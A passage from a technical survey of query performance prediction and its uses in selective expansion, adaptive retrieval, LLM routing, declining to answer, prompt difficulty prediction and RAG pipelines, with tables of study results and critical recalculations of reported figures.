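|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.80 | never |
| 30% | never | never | never |

The best predictors of the time reached a tau of about 0.55, and the median at the 2004 Robust track was around 0.3. So a typical predictor would usually have done harm, and the best would have had about an even chance of helping if a tenth of the queries broke the assumption. *When is Query Performance Prediction Effective?* (Hauff and Azzopardi, 2009) describes a first version of the simulation and treats the thresholds as lower bounds, because the simulated system was given in advance the share of queries to expand.

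The last row is odd because a perfect ranking should always beat expanding everything, since it would leave out exactly the bottom queries, which expansion hurts. This probably happened because the simulation kept MAP constant. Whenever it lowered one query's expanded score, it spread the lost points over other queries at random, which could turn some of the bottom queries into ones that expansion helps. A query's quality would then no longer show whether to expand it, and predicting quality more accurately wouldn't fix that.

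Even at a tau of 0.1, some trials succeeded by luck. A single experiment in which a predictor improves a system is therefore weak evidence that the predictor works.

### Choosing and combining search engines

Hauff and colleagues also simulated a system that has four engines and shows the results of whichever has the highest prediction for the query. This system could work with less accurate predictions. With 50 queries and four engines of nearly equal MAP, a tau of 0.1 was enough for the system to beat the best engine in half the trials. When the best engine's MAP was 50–55% higher than the worst's, tau had to be 0.4. For half the trials to show a statistically significant gain, tau had to be 0.4 with the nearly equal engines and 0.7 with the unequal ones.

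Choosing among similar engines is easier because a wrong choice does little harm and the possible gain is large. The best of the four nearly equal engines had an average MAP of 0.245, and choosing the best engine for each query would have raised it to 0.328.

Real predictors have done much worse than this suggests, and Chifu's team got only about 4% of the possible gain. The simulation made comparing engines easier because it used each engine's true AP scores, partly shuffled, as that engine's predictions, which put the predictions for different engines on the same scale. Real predictions often aren't on the same scale, which is probably one reason why NQC was much worse at comparing engines than at comparing queries in *Breaking Flat*.

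A system can also combine the engines' results and give more weight to lists with higher predictions. In *Beyond Correlations*, Santra, Basuchowdhuri and Ganguly (2026) proposed judging predictors by how much this weighting improves the combined list. They tested 13 predictors with eight engines on the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. The table shows some of the 2019 results, where combining the engines with equal weights gave an AP of 0.500.

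| Predictor | Tau with AP, average over engines | AP of the combined list |
|---|---|---|
| NQC | 0.386 | 0.517 |
| RSD | 0.380 | 0.523 |
| WIG | 0.223 | 0.493 |
| BERT-QPP | 0.190 | 0.498 |
| DM | 0.181 | 0.514 |

RSD, which measures how stable the results are across samples of the top documents, gave the best combined list in both years. It beat equal weights by 4.6% in 2019 and 2.7% in 2020. DM had a lower correlation than WIG and BERT-QPP but was more useful than either.

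The rankings of all 13 predictors by correlation and by usefulness agreed with a tau of 0.48 in 2019 and 0.68 in 2020. Ignoring ties, the predictor with the higher correlation was also the more useful one in 74% of pairs in 2019 and 84% in 2020. Correlation is therefore a fair guide to usefulness here, but it is unreliable for choosing between closely matched predictors. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, since each year had only about 50 queries.

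### Fetching documents only when a model is unsure

Retrieval-augmented generation involves a similar choice about whether to fetch documents. They can supply a fact that the language model lacks, but they can also lead it to a wrong answer on a question that it would otherwise have answered correctly. Adaptive retrieval fetches documents only when the model's confidence seems low.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly from memory. Retrieval corrects half of its wrong answers but turns a tenth of its right answers wrong. A predictor flags 80% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, and the system retrieves only for the flagged questions.

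| Rule | Questions with retrieval | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0 | 60 |
| Retrieve for a random half | 50 | 67 |
| Retrieve for flagged questions | 50 | 74.2 |
| Always retrieve | 100 | 74 |
| Retrieve for exactly the wrong answers | 40 | 80 |

The predictor halves the number of searches, but compared with always retrieving it adds only 0.2 right answers. If p is the chance that an answer from memory is right, skipping retrieval raises accuracy only if

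0.1 × p > 0.5 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be above 83%. Of the 50 questions that the predictor leaves alone, 42 have right answers, or 84%, so skipping retrieval for them barely pays.

Results from real systems are similar. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods on six sets of 500 questions, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a BM25 search of Wikipedia. Eight of the methods were recent systems designed for adaptive retrieval, and 27 were general uncertainty scores. The table gives the accuracy of the best uncertainty score on each set and the share of questions for which it triggered retrieval.

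| Questions | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Best uncertainty score | Share with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.446 | 0.496 | 0.512 | 81% |
| SQuAD | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.318 | 96% |
| TriviaQA | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.662 | 28% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.318 | 0.374 | 0.384 | 98% |
| HotpotQA | 0.286 | 0.410 | 0.414 | 99% |
| MuSiQue | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.104 | 99% |

Uncertainty scores made a clear difference only on TriviaQA, where they avoided most searches and gave higher accuracy than either fixed rule. On four of the other five datasets, the system retrieved for nearly every question. The average gain over always retrieving was 1.5 percentage points, which overstates the benefit because the team picked the best of 27 scores for each dataset after seeing the results.

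The specially designed systems did better on some questions that require combining several facts. DRAGIN reached 0.456 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but it called the model 5.8 times and searched 2.9 times per question. Its signal for when to search had an AUROC of 0.46 there, slightly worse than chance, so its lead probably came from searching repeatedly rather than from timing its searches well.

As with search predictors, how well an uncertainty score predicted errors was only a rough guide to its usefulness. Across the 27 scores, the rankings by AUROC and by final accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.65.

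### How much there is to gain

*Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives a simple limit on how much adaptive retrieval can add. The rescue rate is the share of all questions that the model gets right only with retrieval, and the harm rate is the share it gets right only without retrieval. Deciding perfectly whether to retrieve for each question beats the better of always retrieving and never retrieving by exactly the smaller of the two rates. In the invented example, the rescue rate is 20% and the harm rate is 6%, so perfect decisions add 6 points to the 74% accuracy from always retrieving.

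They then tested real models, using the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence score. The system could read zero, one or five passages, averaging at most two. It had to beat the best simple rule under the same limit, either a fixed number of passages or a random mixture. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the limit applies to a choice between no passages and five.

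| Questions and source of passages | Model | Rescue rate | Harm rate | Limit | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, passages supplied with each question | Qwen, 8 billion | 33.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia | Qwen, 8 billion | 14.7 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 5.1 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia | Qwen, 32 billion | 9.2 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia | Qwen, 8 billion | 16.9 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0.6 |

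When retrieval rarely does harm, even an excellent predictor can hardly improve accuracy. Confidence was more useful when the system could retrieve passages for only half the questions. Choosing those questions by confidence beat choosing them at random in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. The invented predictor also beats a random half, with 74.2 right answers against 67.

However, the system has to generate an answer from memory before it can measure its confidence in that answer. Generating the answer took nearly as long as answering with one passage, so a system choosing between zero passages and one saved time only if it skipped retrieval for at least 73% of questions. When Dong and colleagues included this time, the gains remained in only three of the seven settings. A score available before the answer is generated, such as Internal Confidence, would avoid most of the delay.

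The study also distinguishes predicting which answers are wrong from predicting which questions retrieval will help. The decision to retrieve depends on the second, because documents don't fix every wrong answer. Confidence predicted fairly well which questions would benefit from a first passage, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.74. It was close to chance at predicting which would benefit from going from one passage to five (0.44 to 0.58).

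*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result on medical questions: confidence was less informative where retrieval helped more. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, confidence had an AUROC of 0.78 on licensing exam questions, where retrieval raised accuracy by only 2.4 points. On specialist questions, the AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, while retrieval raised accuracy by 11.2 points, from 14.8% to 26.0%.

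Lucky guesses may be part of the explanation. The specialist questions have ten options, so guessing gets 10% right, and most of the model's right answers may have been guesses that no confidence score could identify. But five much larger models, which got 31–58% right, had AUROCs of only 0.41 to 0.61 for their stated confidence. The failure also lowers accuracy less than the paper's title suggests. Retrieval turned only 13 of the 500 specialist answers from right to wrong, so even a perfect predictor would have been less than 3 percentage points more accurate than always retrieving.

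### Sending hard questions to a stronger model

A router sends each question to one of several language models, usually to save money by giving easy questions to a cheap one. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that a perfect router would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model, or match its quality at 85% lower cost.

Real routers get little of this. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The five most accurate methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, and the best were still 10 to 30 points below a perfect choice of model. A simple method that looks up how the models did on similar past questions was among the top two or three on most benchmarks. The team's explanation is that routers mostly learn which models are better overall, not which will get a particular question right. Training eight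 of the routers on about ten times as many questions, with larger encoders and further tuning, raised accuracy by 1.24 points on average.

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) compares six commercial routers in 14 settings with a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, weighted to match the router's average cost. The routers were 1.0 to 10.5 points less accurate than the random choice, though the smallest gap was within the margin of error.

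A better estimate of difficulty wouldn't necessarily help, because the hardest questions defeat both models. Wang and colleagues use a standard formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(d − θ)). Here is an example with abilities of 0 and 2:

| Difficulty | Weak model | Strong model | Gain from the strong model |
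|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 98% | 10 points |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 10 points |

Sending a question to the strong model helps most when the question's difficulty is halfway between the two models' abilities. In the team's tests, sending the second-hardest fifth of questions to the strong model gave an accuracy 6.3 points higher than sending the hardest fifth. So even a system that ranked every question's difficulty perfectly would waste much of its money if it sent the hardest ones to the strong model. Selective expansion had the same problem, because expansion doesn't always hurt the queries that perform poorly.

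### Declining to answer

Predicting failure is exactly what a system needs to decide when to decline a question, because declining helps only if the answer would have been wrong. The invented predictor is therefore much more useful here than for retrieval, where it hardly improved accuracy. If the model declines the 50 flagged questions and answers the other 50, it gets 42 right. The accuracy of the answers it gives rises from 60% to 84%, but it also withholds 18 answers that would have been right.

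Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of an error:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer everything | Decline flagged questions | Decline everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20 | 34 | 0 |
| 9 points | −300 | −30 | 0 |

With the heavier penalty, the predictor prevents most of the damage, but not answering would still be better, because 84% accuracy is below the 90% needed for answering to be worthwhile.

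AUROC doesn't show this directly. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), which studies models that process audio, also measures accuracy as the system rejects more of its least certain answers, and reports the area under that curve. NIST's 2004 measure worked similarly, dropping the topics predicted to do worst. The area averages over many possible cut-offs, so someone with a particular use in mind should look at the curve near the cut-off they would choose.

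### Simulations with language models

Nobody seems to have repeated Hauff's simulation for language models, testing predictors at every level of AUROC to find the threshold at which retrieval, routing or declining starts to help. The closest work adds random noise to true success rates, as *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) did at low, medium and high levels. Its method combines routing with cascading, which tries a series of models until an answer seems good enough. The method's advantage shrank as the noise grew.

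Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, came closer. Their system writes mathematical proofs that a computer checks, and after each failure it decides whether to try again or start over with a different plan. They gave it the true chance of success for each step, then added errors with a standard deviation of a few percentage points. The table shows the average computation it saved compared with making a fixed number of attempts, while solving the same share of problems.

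| Information about the chance of success | Computation saved |
|---|---|
| Exact | 71.9% |
| Errors of 2 percentage points | 38.6% |
| Errors of 3 percentage points | 27.7% |
| The real predictor, based on earlier failed attempts | 28.2% |

At the highest noise level tested, the saving was 13.1%. Errors as small as 3 points probably matter because many steps have a very low chance of success, and an error of that size can make a 1% chance look like a 4% chance. The real predictor was about as useful as one with errors of 3 points, and it still saved more than a quarter of the computation. The test covered only 43 problems, but the average saving over 16 splits of the data was similar, at 24.1%.

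Even a rough prediction can help this system, because a failed attempt wastes only computation and the proof checker rejects every wrong proof. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such checker, so an overconfident prediction lets a wrong answer reach the user.

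## Search predictors applied directly to prompts

Several teams have taken predictors designed for search queries and run them on prompts. For text, they have mainly used a dataset called PromptSET. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues built it from 11,469 questions in TriviaQA and HotpotQA for *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025). HotpotQA's questions often require combining facts from several documents.

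Two small language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral-Nemo, reworded each question nine times. The models then answered all 114,690 prompts, and the team marked the answers against the datasets' reference answers. A predictor must forecast from the prompt alone whether the answer was right.

The models were told to keep the meaning the same but didn't always do so. One question asks in which city the Blue and White Niles meet. A rewording that asked for the "geographical location" got the answer "Sudan's confluence", which counts as wrong because the reference answer is Khartoum. Another question, about which member of the Monkees was born in Maryland but grew up in Washington DC, became a question about the Monkee "with a connection to the nation's capital". Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording therefore comes from changes in what was asked. These changes may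 also explain why rewordings closer to the original got more right answers. Razavi's team takes that pattern as a sign that the model had seen the original questions in training.

When a model answered the original question correctly, it usually answered many of the rewordings correctly, but when it got the original wrong, it most often succeeded on only one of the ten wordings. The rewordings could be used to test whether a predictor can choose between wordings of the same question, but the scoring mixes all the prompts together, so a predictor can do well just by recognising easy questions.

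### Replacing the documents with rewordings

Razavi's team left out every predictor that needs a list of results or, like IDF, a document collection. The four remaining predictors use a word's position among other words to measure how specific it is.

These four predictors start from word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together. They link each word of the prompt to its nearest neighbours, link those neighbours to their own, and measure the word's position in the resulting network. Degree centrality, for example, depends on how many links the word has, and closeness centrality depends on how few steps separate it from the other words.

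*VAP3*, an anonymous 2025 draft that apparently has no published version, adapted three more ideas. It used the rewordings in place of the search results or sampled answers that the original methods use.

| Method | What the original compares | What the draft compares |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The vocabulary of the results and of the collection | The prompt and its rewordings |
| Entropy | The possible outputs of a language model | The token representations of the prompt and its rewordings |
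| Embedding volume | The vectors of the query and the documents | The vectors of the prompt and its rewordings |

Embedding volume is the volume of a box drawn around the vectors of the prompt and its rewordings. The draft treats a small volume as a sign that the model can answer. A second version adds up the volumes step by step.

The new clarity score shares little with the original except the formula, relative entropy. The original predicts success when divergence from the collection is high, but the draft describes it as doing so when divergence is low. Low divergence is a plausible good sign for the new score, because it means that the rewordings resemble each other. But similar questions can get different answers, and the score uses neither the answers nor any background collection. Replacing the documents with rewordings also turned clarity and volume from post-retrieval predictors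 into pre-generation ones, which are usually less accurate.

### Results on TriviaQA

None of the untrained methods did much better than guessing on TriviaQA. The four specificity predictors were right on 48–51% of the prompts, the two volume methods on 55–56%, clarity on 55% and entropy on 46%.

Llama's forecasts of its own success were right 47% of the time. It predicted success for 98% of the prompts it went on to answer correctly (a recall of 0.98), but only 46% of its predicted successes were real (a precision of 0.46). These figures imply that Llama predicted success for about 97% of all prompts.

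Trained predictors did better. BERT-PE, which fine-tunes BERT on queries with known results, was right on 65% of the prompts, and an ordinary text classifier on 66%. The draft's own method, also called VAP3, reached 69%. It extends BERT-PE in two ways:

1. It pairs the prompt with each of its rewordings, makes a prediction for every pair and averages the predictions.
2. During training, it also shifts the prompt's token vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and learns to give the right forecast anyway. This is meant to stop trivial changes, such as typing errors, from affecting the forecast.

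The draft doesn't test these two additions separately.

### Checking the HotpotQA figures

On HotpotQA the draft reports an accuracy of 73% for VAP3, compared with 71% for BERT-PE. But right answers are rare on these questions, so a predictor can have high accuracy just by forecasting failure every time. The reported figures are enough to work out how rare. Let s be the share of prompts that the model answered correctly, A the predictor's accuracy, R its recall and P its precision. It wrongly forecasts failure for s(1 − R) of the prompts and wrongly forecasts success for s(R/P − R). These errors add up to 1 − A, so

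s = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

For VAP3, A is 0.730, R is 0.589 and P is 0.436, which gives an s of 0.23. The last column of the table is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that the predictor identifies. Guessing or making the same forecast every time gives 50%.

| Predictor | Reported accuracy | Implied share of right answers | Accuracy of always forecasting failure | Balanced accuracy |
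|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's own forecast | 17% | 11% | 89% | 51% |
| Closeness centrality | 55% | 11% | 89% | 54% |
| BERT-PE | 71% | 11% | 89% | 66% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 23% | 77% | 49% |
| Prompt clarity | 52% | 23% | 77% | 53% |
| Entropy | 42% | 23% | 77% | 46% |
| VAP3 | 73% | 23% | 77% | 68% |

Always predicting failure would have been more accurate than every method in the table. Except for the text classifier's, the rows also come from two different sets of labels. The rows with 11% match Razavi's published figures exactly, so they were probably copied, and the other methods were probably run on different prompts or marked differently. The text classifier fits neither set, since its figures imply that 48% of the answers were right.

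The draft reports an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.50 for VAP3 and 0.32 for BERT-PE. This comparison favours VAP3 because precision and F1 both rise when right answers are more common. On a set with 23% right answers, BERT-PE's F1 would be about 0.47 if it recognised right and wrong answers as well as it did in the reported test.

TriviaQA has the same problem. VAP3's figures imply that 67% of the answers were right, while BERT-PE's imply about 46%. Always predicting success on VAP3's set would give 67% accuracy and an F1 of 0.80, compared with VAP3's 69% and 0.78. VAP3's balanced accuracy is about 63%, slightly below BERT-PE's 65%. The trained predictors detect some signal on both datasets, but there is no good evidence that VAP3 improves on BERT-PE.

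The choice of cut-off put the specificity predictors at a further disadvantage on HotpotQA. Their scores have no natural cut-off, so Razavi's team counted every score above the mean as a forecast of success. Closeness centrality therefore forecast success for about 46% of the prompts, when only 11% succeeded. Even a perfect ordering of the prompts would have been only 66% accurate with this cut-off. AUROC, which needs no cut-off, would have avoided this problem. But the specificity scores were also useless on TriviaQA, where the cut-off does little harm because nearly half the answers were right.

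### Making pictures and finding them

*PQPP* tested whether the same texts are hard for both image generators and search engines. It used 10,000 varied photo captions and 200 prompts written to test image generators. Two generators, GLIDE and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), each made two pictures from every text. People rated each picture from −1 (unrealistic) to 2 (showing more than half of the things mentioned). Two retrieval models, CLIP and BLIP-2, used the same texts to search about 118,000 photos, and people checked nearly 1.4 million possible matches.

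Difficulty in one task was almost unrelated to difficulty in the other. The linear correlation between the picture ratings and the share of relevant photos in the first ten results was 0.135, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. With a measure based on the rank of the first relevant photo, the correlation was 0.072.

Photos matching captions about people playing sports were easy to find because the collection has many of them, but the generators had trouble with the poses and with actions such as swinging a racket. Objects with many specific attributes were often easy to generate but hard to find. Some texts were hard in both tasks, including the misspelled "gel wrist wrest".

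But the two generators also seemed to differ. The team trained BERT to predict quality for one system from the text alone, then tested it on other systems. The table gives linear correlations.

| Tested on | Trained on the same system | Trained on the other system for the same task | Trained on a system for the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE (generator) | 0.566 | 0.165 | 0.108 |
| SDXL (generator) | 0.281 | 0.150 | 0.103 |
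| CLIP (search) | 0.451 | 0.420 | 0.165 |
| BLIP-2 (search) | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.155 |

A predictor trained on one search engine worked almost as well on the other. But a predictor trained on one image generator hardly worked on the other, and its performance dropped nearly as much as when it was applied to search. Much of what makes a prompt hard may therefore be specific to the generator, at least for these two. The ratings are also noisy because they cover only two pictures per generator, and this lowers all correlations with them.

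The benchmark included the same kind of specificity predictors as PromptSET. Their correlations with quality were at most 0.133 for the generators and even lower, at most 0.077, for the search engines. Since they failed at image search too, their failure on prompts doesn't show that generation is unusual.

### Keeping the aim but changing the features

Two other projects took the general idea from QPP but built their predictors from a language model's outputs. *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025, since renamed *PIE*) predicts the quality of long outputs such as summaries, translations and computer programs. Like a ranked list of search results, these outputs can be partly good, so the method predicts a score between 0 and 1 instead of a chance of being right. It also gives an interval that should contain the true score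 95% of the time.

A Llama model with 11 billion parameters produced three outputs for each input, and a random forest used the agreement among them to predict a score and an interval. Across 11 datasets, the root mean square error was 0.14 with the best measure of agreement. Showing a language model up to 16 scored examples and asking it for the score directly gave errors of 0.22 to 0.23.

Hsu and colleagues emphasise that the method's error levels off after only 16 training examples, but the error was 0.17 with both four and 16 examples. The method may mostly learn the average score from so few examples, and the main comparison doesn't include a predictor that always gives the average. For the fluency of summaries, the error was only 0.02 because nearly all the summaries had similar scores, and the predictions correlated poorly with the true scores.

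The intervals were too narrow. With the best measure of agreement, they contained the true score about 79% of the time instead of 95%. With stated confidence as the input, that fell to 6% or 16%, depending on how the team asked for the confidence. The team attributes much of this to the random forest. Another regression method gave better intervals but did worse on other measures.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to content moderation, where a system must decide whether to trust a language model's judgment or send the case to a person. The model gives one of four answers: the content breaks the rule, it doesn't, the evidence is insufficient, or the rule is unclear. A regression trained on cases with known answers then predicts whether the model is right, using the probabilities of the four answers, the model's stated confidence, and whether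 it chose one of the two inconclusive answers.

On a set of English texts, this raised AUROC for all seven models tested, by 0.002 to 0.099 over the best single score based on token probabilities. On videos in 12 languages, it lowered AUROC for six of nine models, although most of the drops were small and each test contained only 45 errors.

The team also reports large savings. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, the expected cost was $38, compared with $132 for the best single score and $127 for trusting every answer. But the cost formula counts each caught error twice, because it charges only for missed errors and then also subtracts the cost of the caught ones. The published figures imply that the system sent 148 cases to reviewers, of which the model had gotten 95 wrong, and missed 40 other errors. The reviews cost about $89 and the missed errors about $38, for a total of $127, the same as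 trusting every answer. By the same calculation, the system didn't save money for any of the other models either.

The system broke even because the team assumed that a review costs 64% as much as a missed error, and 64% of the cases the system sent to reviewers were errors. If reviews cost less than that, the system would save money. It did much better than the single score, which would cost about $229 by the same calculation.

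### Why the search predictors failed on prompts

One explanation for the near-chance results is that the predictors lost the collection statistics they depend on. The other is that generation fails for different reasons than retrieval.

The experiments on text can't separate the two explanations. IDF, SCQ and VAR were never tested on prompts, and the clarity score was adapted to use neither search results nor a collection. A method can fail after such changes even if search and generation fail for the same reasons. The image experiments also support the first explanation, because specificity predictors that used no collection statistics did badly even at search.

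But the missing statistics are probably only part of the problem. The correlation of 0.135 is direct evidence that the texts that are hard for image generation differ from those that are hard for image search, though this may not apply to written answers. For factual questions, restoring the word counts might not be enough, because a rare name may help a search but suggest that an answer from memory is less likely to be correct.

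BERT did well when trained on the right image generator, so generation can be predictable from the prompt. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) reports a similar result for prompts used in requirements engineering, which means specifying what software should do. A random forest explained about 41% of the variation in performance from linguistic features of the prompts, compared with only about 16% for a linear method. A fixed formula that adds up such features may therefore miss much of the information in them.

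A record of a model's past results might replace some of the missing statistics. *RPRA* (2026) asked models to predict, before answering, how a judge model would score their answers. Small models made better predictions when the prompt included a "report card" of their results on different datasets. Such a record can show which kinds of question a model answers well, but it contains no information about the particular question being asked.

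Testing the two explanations would require a language model whose training data is public. Researchers could calculate IDF and SCQ from that data for the PromptSET questions, then use the scores to predict both whether the model answers correctly and whether a search of the same documents succeeds. If the scores predicted both equally well, the missing statistics would be the main explanation. If they worked only for the search, or if rare words predicted success in one task and failure in the other, the difference between the tasks would matter more.

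## Systems in which search feeds a language model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has two steps, searching and answering. Developers often add a third, in which a language model judges the documents or the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) gives the example of a question about who sang a duet with the country singer Reba McEntire. The model is likely to answer correctly, "Linda Davis", if the prompt includes a useful passage, but it may answer "Trisha Yearwood" if the passage is unhelpful.

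The search engine may miss the useful passage, the model may fail to use it, or the judge may mark a wrong answer as right. Errors can also go unnoticed. For example, a model that learned about Linda Davis in training may answer correctly even if the search found nothing useful.

### Queries that are hard for only one step

*Failing Forward*, an anonymous draft for the 2026 SIGIR conference on information retrieval, tests whether the same queries are hard for all three steps. It uses the 226 queries from TREC's Deep Learning tracks of 2019 to 2022 and counts the quarter with the worst results at each step as hard.

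| Task | A query is hard if | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The first ten results have low nDCG | BM25 and a dense engine |
| Generation | The answer is unlike the passages that people judged relevant | Llama (3 billion parameters) and Qwen (8 billion) |
| Judging | A language model's relevance labels often differ from the human ones | The same two models |

Fewer than 10% of the queries were hard for all three tasks, and about half of each task's hard queries were hard for that task alone. If each task's hard set were a random quarter of the queries, 56% (0.75 × 0.75) of each set would be hard for that task alone, so the sets overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. The 10% figure is less informative, because random sets would give 1.6% and identical sets only 25%.

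Changing the engine or the model changed which queries were hard but not how much the sets of hard queries overlapped. This stability is weak evidence for the draft's inference that difficulty comes from the queries more than from the systems, because nearly unrelated sets will overlap by about the same amount whichever systems produce them.

The draft also doesn't test a working pipeline. The models answered without the retrieved documents, so the results can't show how often a failed search leads to a bad answer. Both models are small, and the scoring, which uses BERTScore, is rough. BERTScore compares the words of two texts by their vectors. Like ROUGE-L, it can give a high score to an answer with one wrong name and a low score to a short correct one. These scoring errors would reduce the measured overlap even if the same queries were hard for both tasks.

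A language model then suggested reasons for the failures. Common ones were numerical data and ambiguous subjects for retrieval, and recent information and technical knowledge for generation. When the team added the relevant reason to the prompt, a language model judge preferred the new answer in 53% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the year. The team didn't try adding an irrelevant reason, so any extra instruction might have helped. (The draft's references also list a published version of VAP3, which Negar Arabzadeh and Ebrahim Bagheri presented at SIGIR in 2025.)

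### Judging every search result

Most search predictors give a single score that isn't tied to any particular measure of quality. Chuan Meng and colleagues took a different approach in *Query Performance Prediction using Relevance Judgments Generated by Large Language Models*. Their method, QPP-GenRE, has two steps:

1. A language model reads the query with one result at a time and labels the result "Relevant" or "Irrelevant".
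2. The method treats these labels as if people had made them and calculates whichever measure is wanted.

If the model marks the results at ranks 2 and 4 as relevant, the reciprocal rank (1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result) is 0.5. The paper's nDCG formula gives a relevant result 1 point at rank 1 and 1/log₂(rank) points at lower ranks, so this list gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points. The best order would put the two relevant results at ranks 1 and 2, for 2 points, so nDCG is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

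If the model reads further and finds a third relevant result at rank 30, the best possible total rises to 2.63 and nDCG over the first ten results falls to 0.57. The reciprocal rank stays the same. Predicting nDCG therefore requires judging many more results than the ten it scores.

Meng's team trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human relevance labels. The table gives linear correlations with nDCG for BM25. In the third row, the same model, trained on known scores, read the first ten results and gave a score directly.

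| Predictor | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQC | 0.468 | 0.508 | 0.134 | 0.360 |
| WIG | 0.520 | 0.615 | 0.311 | 0.350 |
| Asking for a score directly | 0.313 | 0.309 | 0.264 | −0.075 |
| QPP-GenRE, 10 results judged | 0.605 | 0.490 | 0.462 | 0.316 |
| QPP-GenRE, 200 results judged | 0.724 | 0.638 | 0.546 | 0.388 |

When it judged 200 results, QPP-GenRE did best every year, though its lead over WIG was small in 2020 and 2022. Its advantage was clearer in predicting reciprocal rank, where its correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56 and no other predictor exceeded 0.34. Asking for a score directly worked poorly, as it had in the DRAQ experiments.

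The individual labels were not very accurate. On the 2019 queries, the model found 30% of the passages that NIST's judges had called relevant, and 42% of the passages it labelled relevant were not. The predictions could still be useful because they only have to put queries in the right order. A model that misses 70% of the relevant passages for every query will still tend to find more of them for queries that have more.

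Judging 200 results took 2.8 seconds per query, compared with 0.03 seconds for BERT-QPP. Meng's team suggests using the method for patent and legal searches, where people will wait longer. The team argues that prediction is useful even though a system that can identify relevant results could move them to the top, because many lists don't need reordering and a reranker based on GPT-4 takes about 20 times as long as judging 100 results. A prediction could show when the reranker is worth using.

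Predicting search quality well doesn't guarantee that you can predict the quality of the final answer. In an experiment cited by Meng's team, Salemi and Zamani combined a language model's relevance judgments into one score for each search. The scores correlated only weakly with the quality of the answers written from the search results.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

The same approach works on the answer itself. FActScore splits a long answer into short factual claims and reports the share that a reference source supports. If an answer makes four claims and the source supports three, the answer scores 0.75. As with QPP-GenRE, a person can look at the separate judgments to see what lowered the score.

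QPP-GenRE can't count relevant documents ranked below the ones it judges, and FActScore can't count facts that the answer leaves out. Without a penalty for short answers, FActScore gives a perfect score to an answer whose only claim is supported.

In RAG, the reference source is often the retrieved documents. MiniCheck, for example, scores how well a document supports a sentence, from 0 to 1. This score measures faithfulness to the documents, not truth. A retrieved passage that wrongly credits Trisha Yearwood with the duet fully supports the wrong answer, and the correct answer has no support if no passage mentions the correct singer. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes taking faithfulness into account when estimating uncertainty, instead of relying on it alone.

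### Rerankers that predict their own performance

If a reranker could predict the quality of its own ranking, the pipeline would need no separate predictor. To test whether rerankers can do this, Guo and colleagues had each one read 100 passages retrieved by BM25 and write out a new order, once without randomness and then 20 more times with it. They measured how well the 20 later orders agreed with the first.

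The team chose how to measure agreement between two rankings based on what they wanted to predict. To predict precision, the share of the top ten passages that are relevant, they used the share of top-ten passages that the two rankings had in common. To predict nDCG, they gave more weight to agreement near the top. The table compares this method with an untrained version of QPP-GenRE, using Spearman correlations averaged over the four years.

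| Reranker | nDCG, agreement | nDCG, judging passages | Precision, agreement | Precision, judging passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.337 | 0.268 | 0.379 | 0.436 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.336 | 0.289 | 0.424 | 0.403 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.373 | 0.371 | 0.423 | 0.548 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.394 | 0.295 | 0.454 | 0.544 |

Agreement predicted nDCG better for all four rerankers, and judging predicted precision better for three. The team attributes this to the judges accepting too many irrelevant passages. These errors do less harm near the top of the list, where most passages are relevant, but nDCG also depends on the number of relevant passages further down. Meng's trained model instead rejected too many relevant passages, so correcting for the error requires knowing which way a particular judge errs.

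The rerankers could also generate a confidence score while ranking, but these scores were nearly useless. Most were above 0.8 regardless of the quality of the ranking, and larger models did no better.

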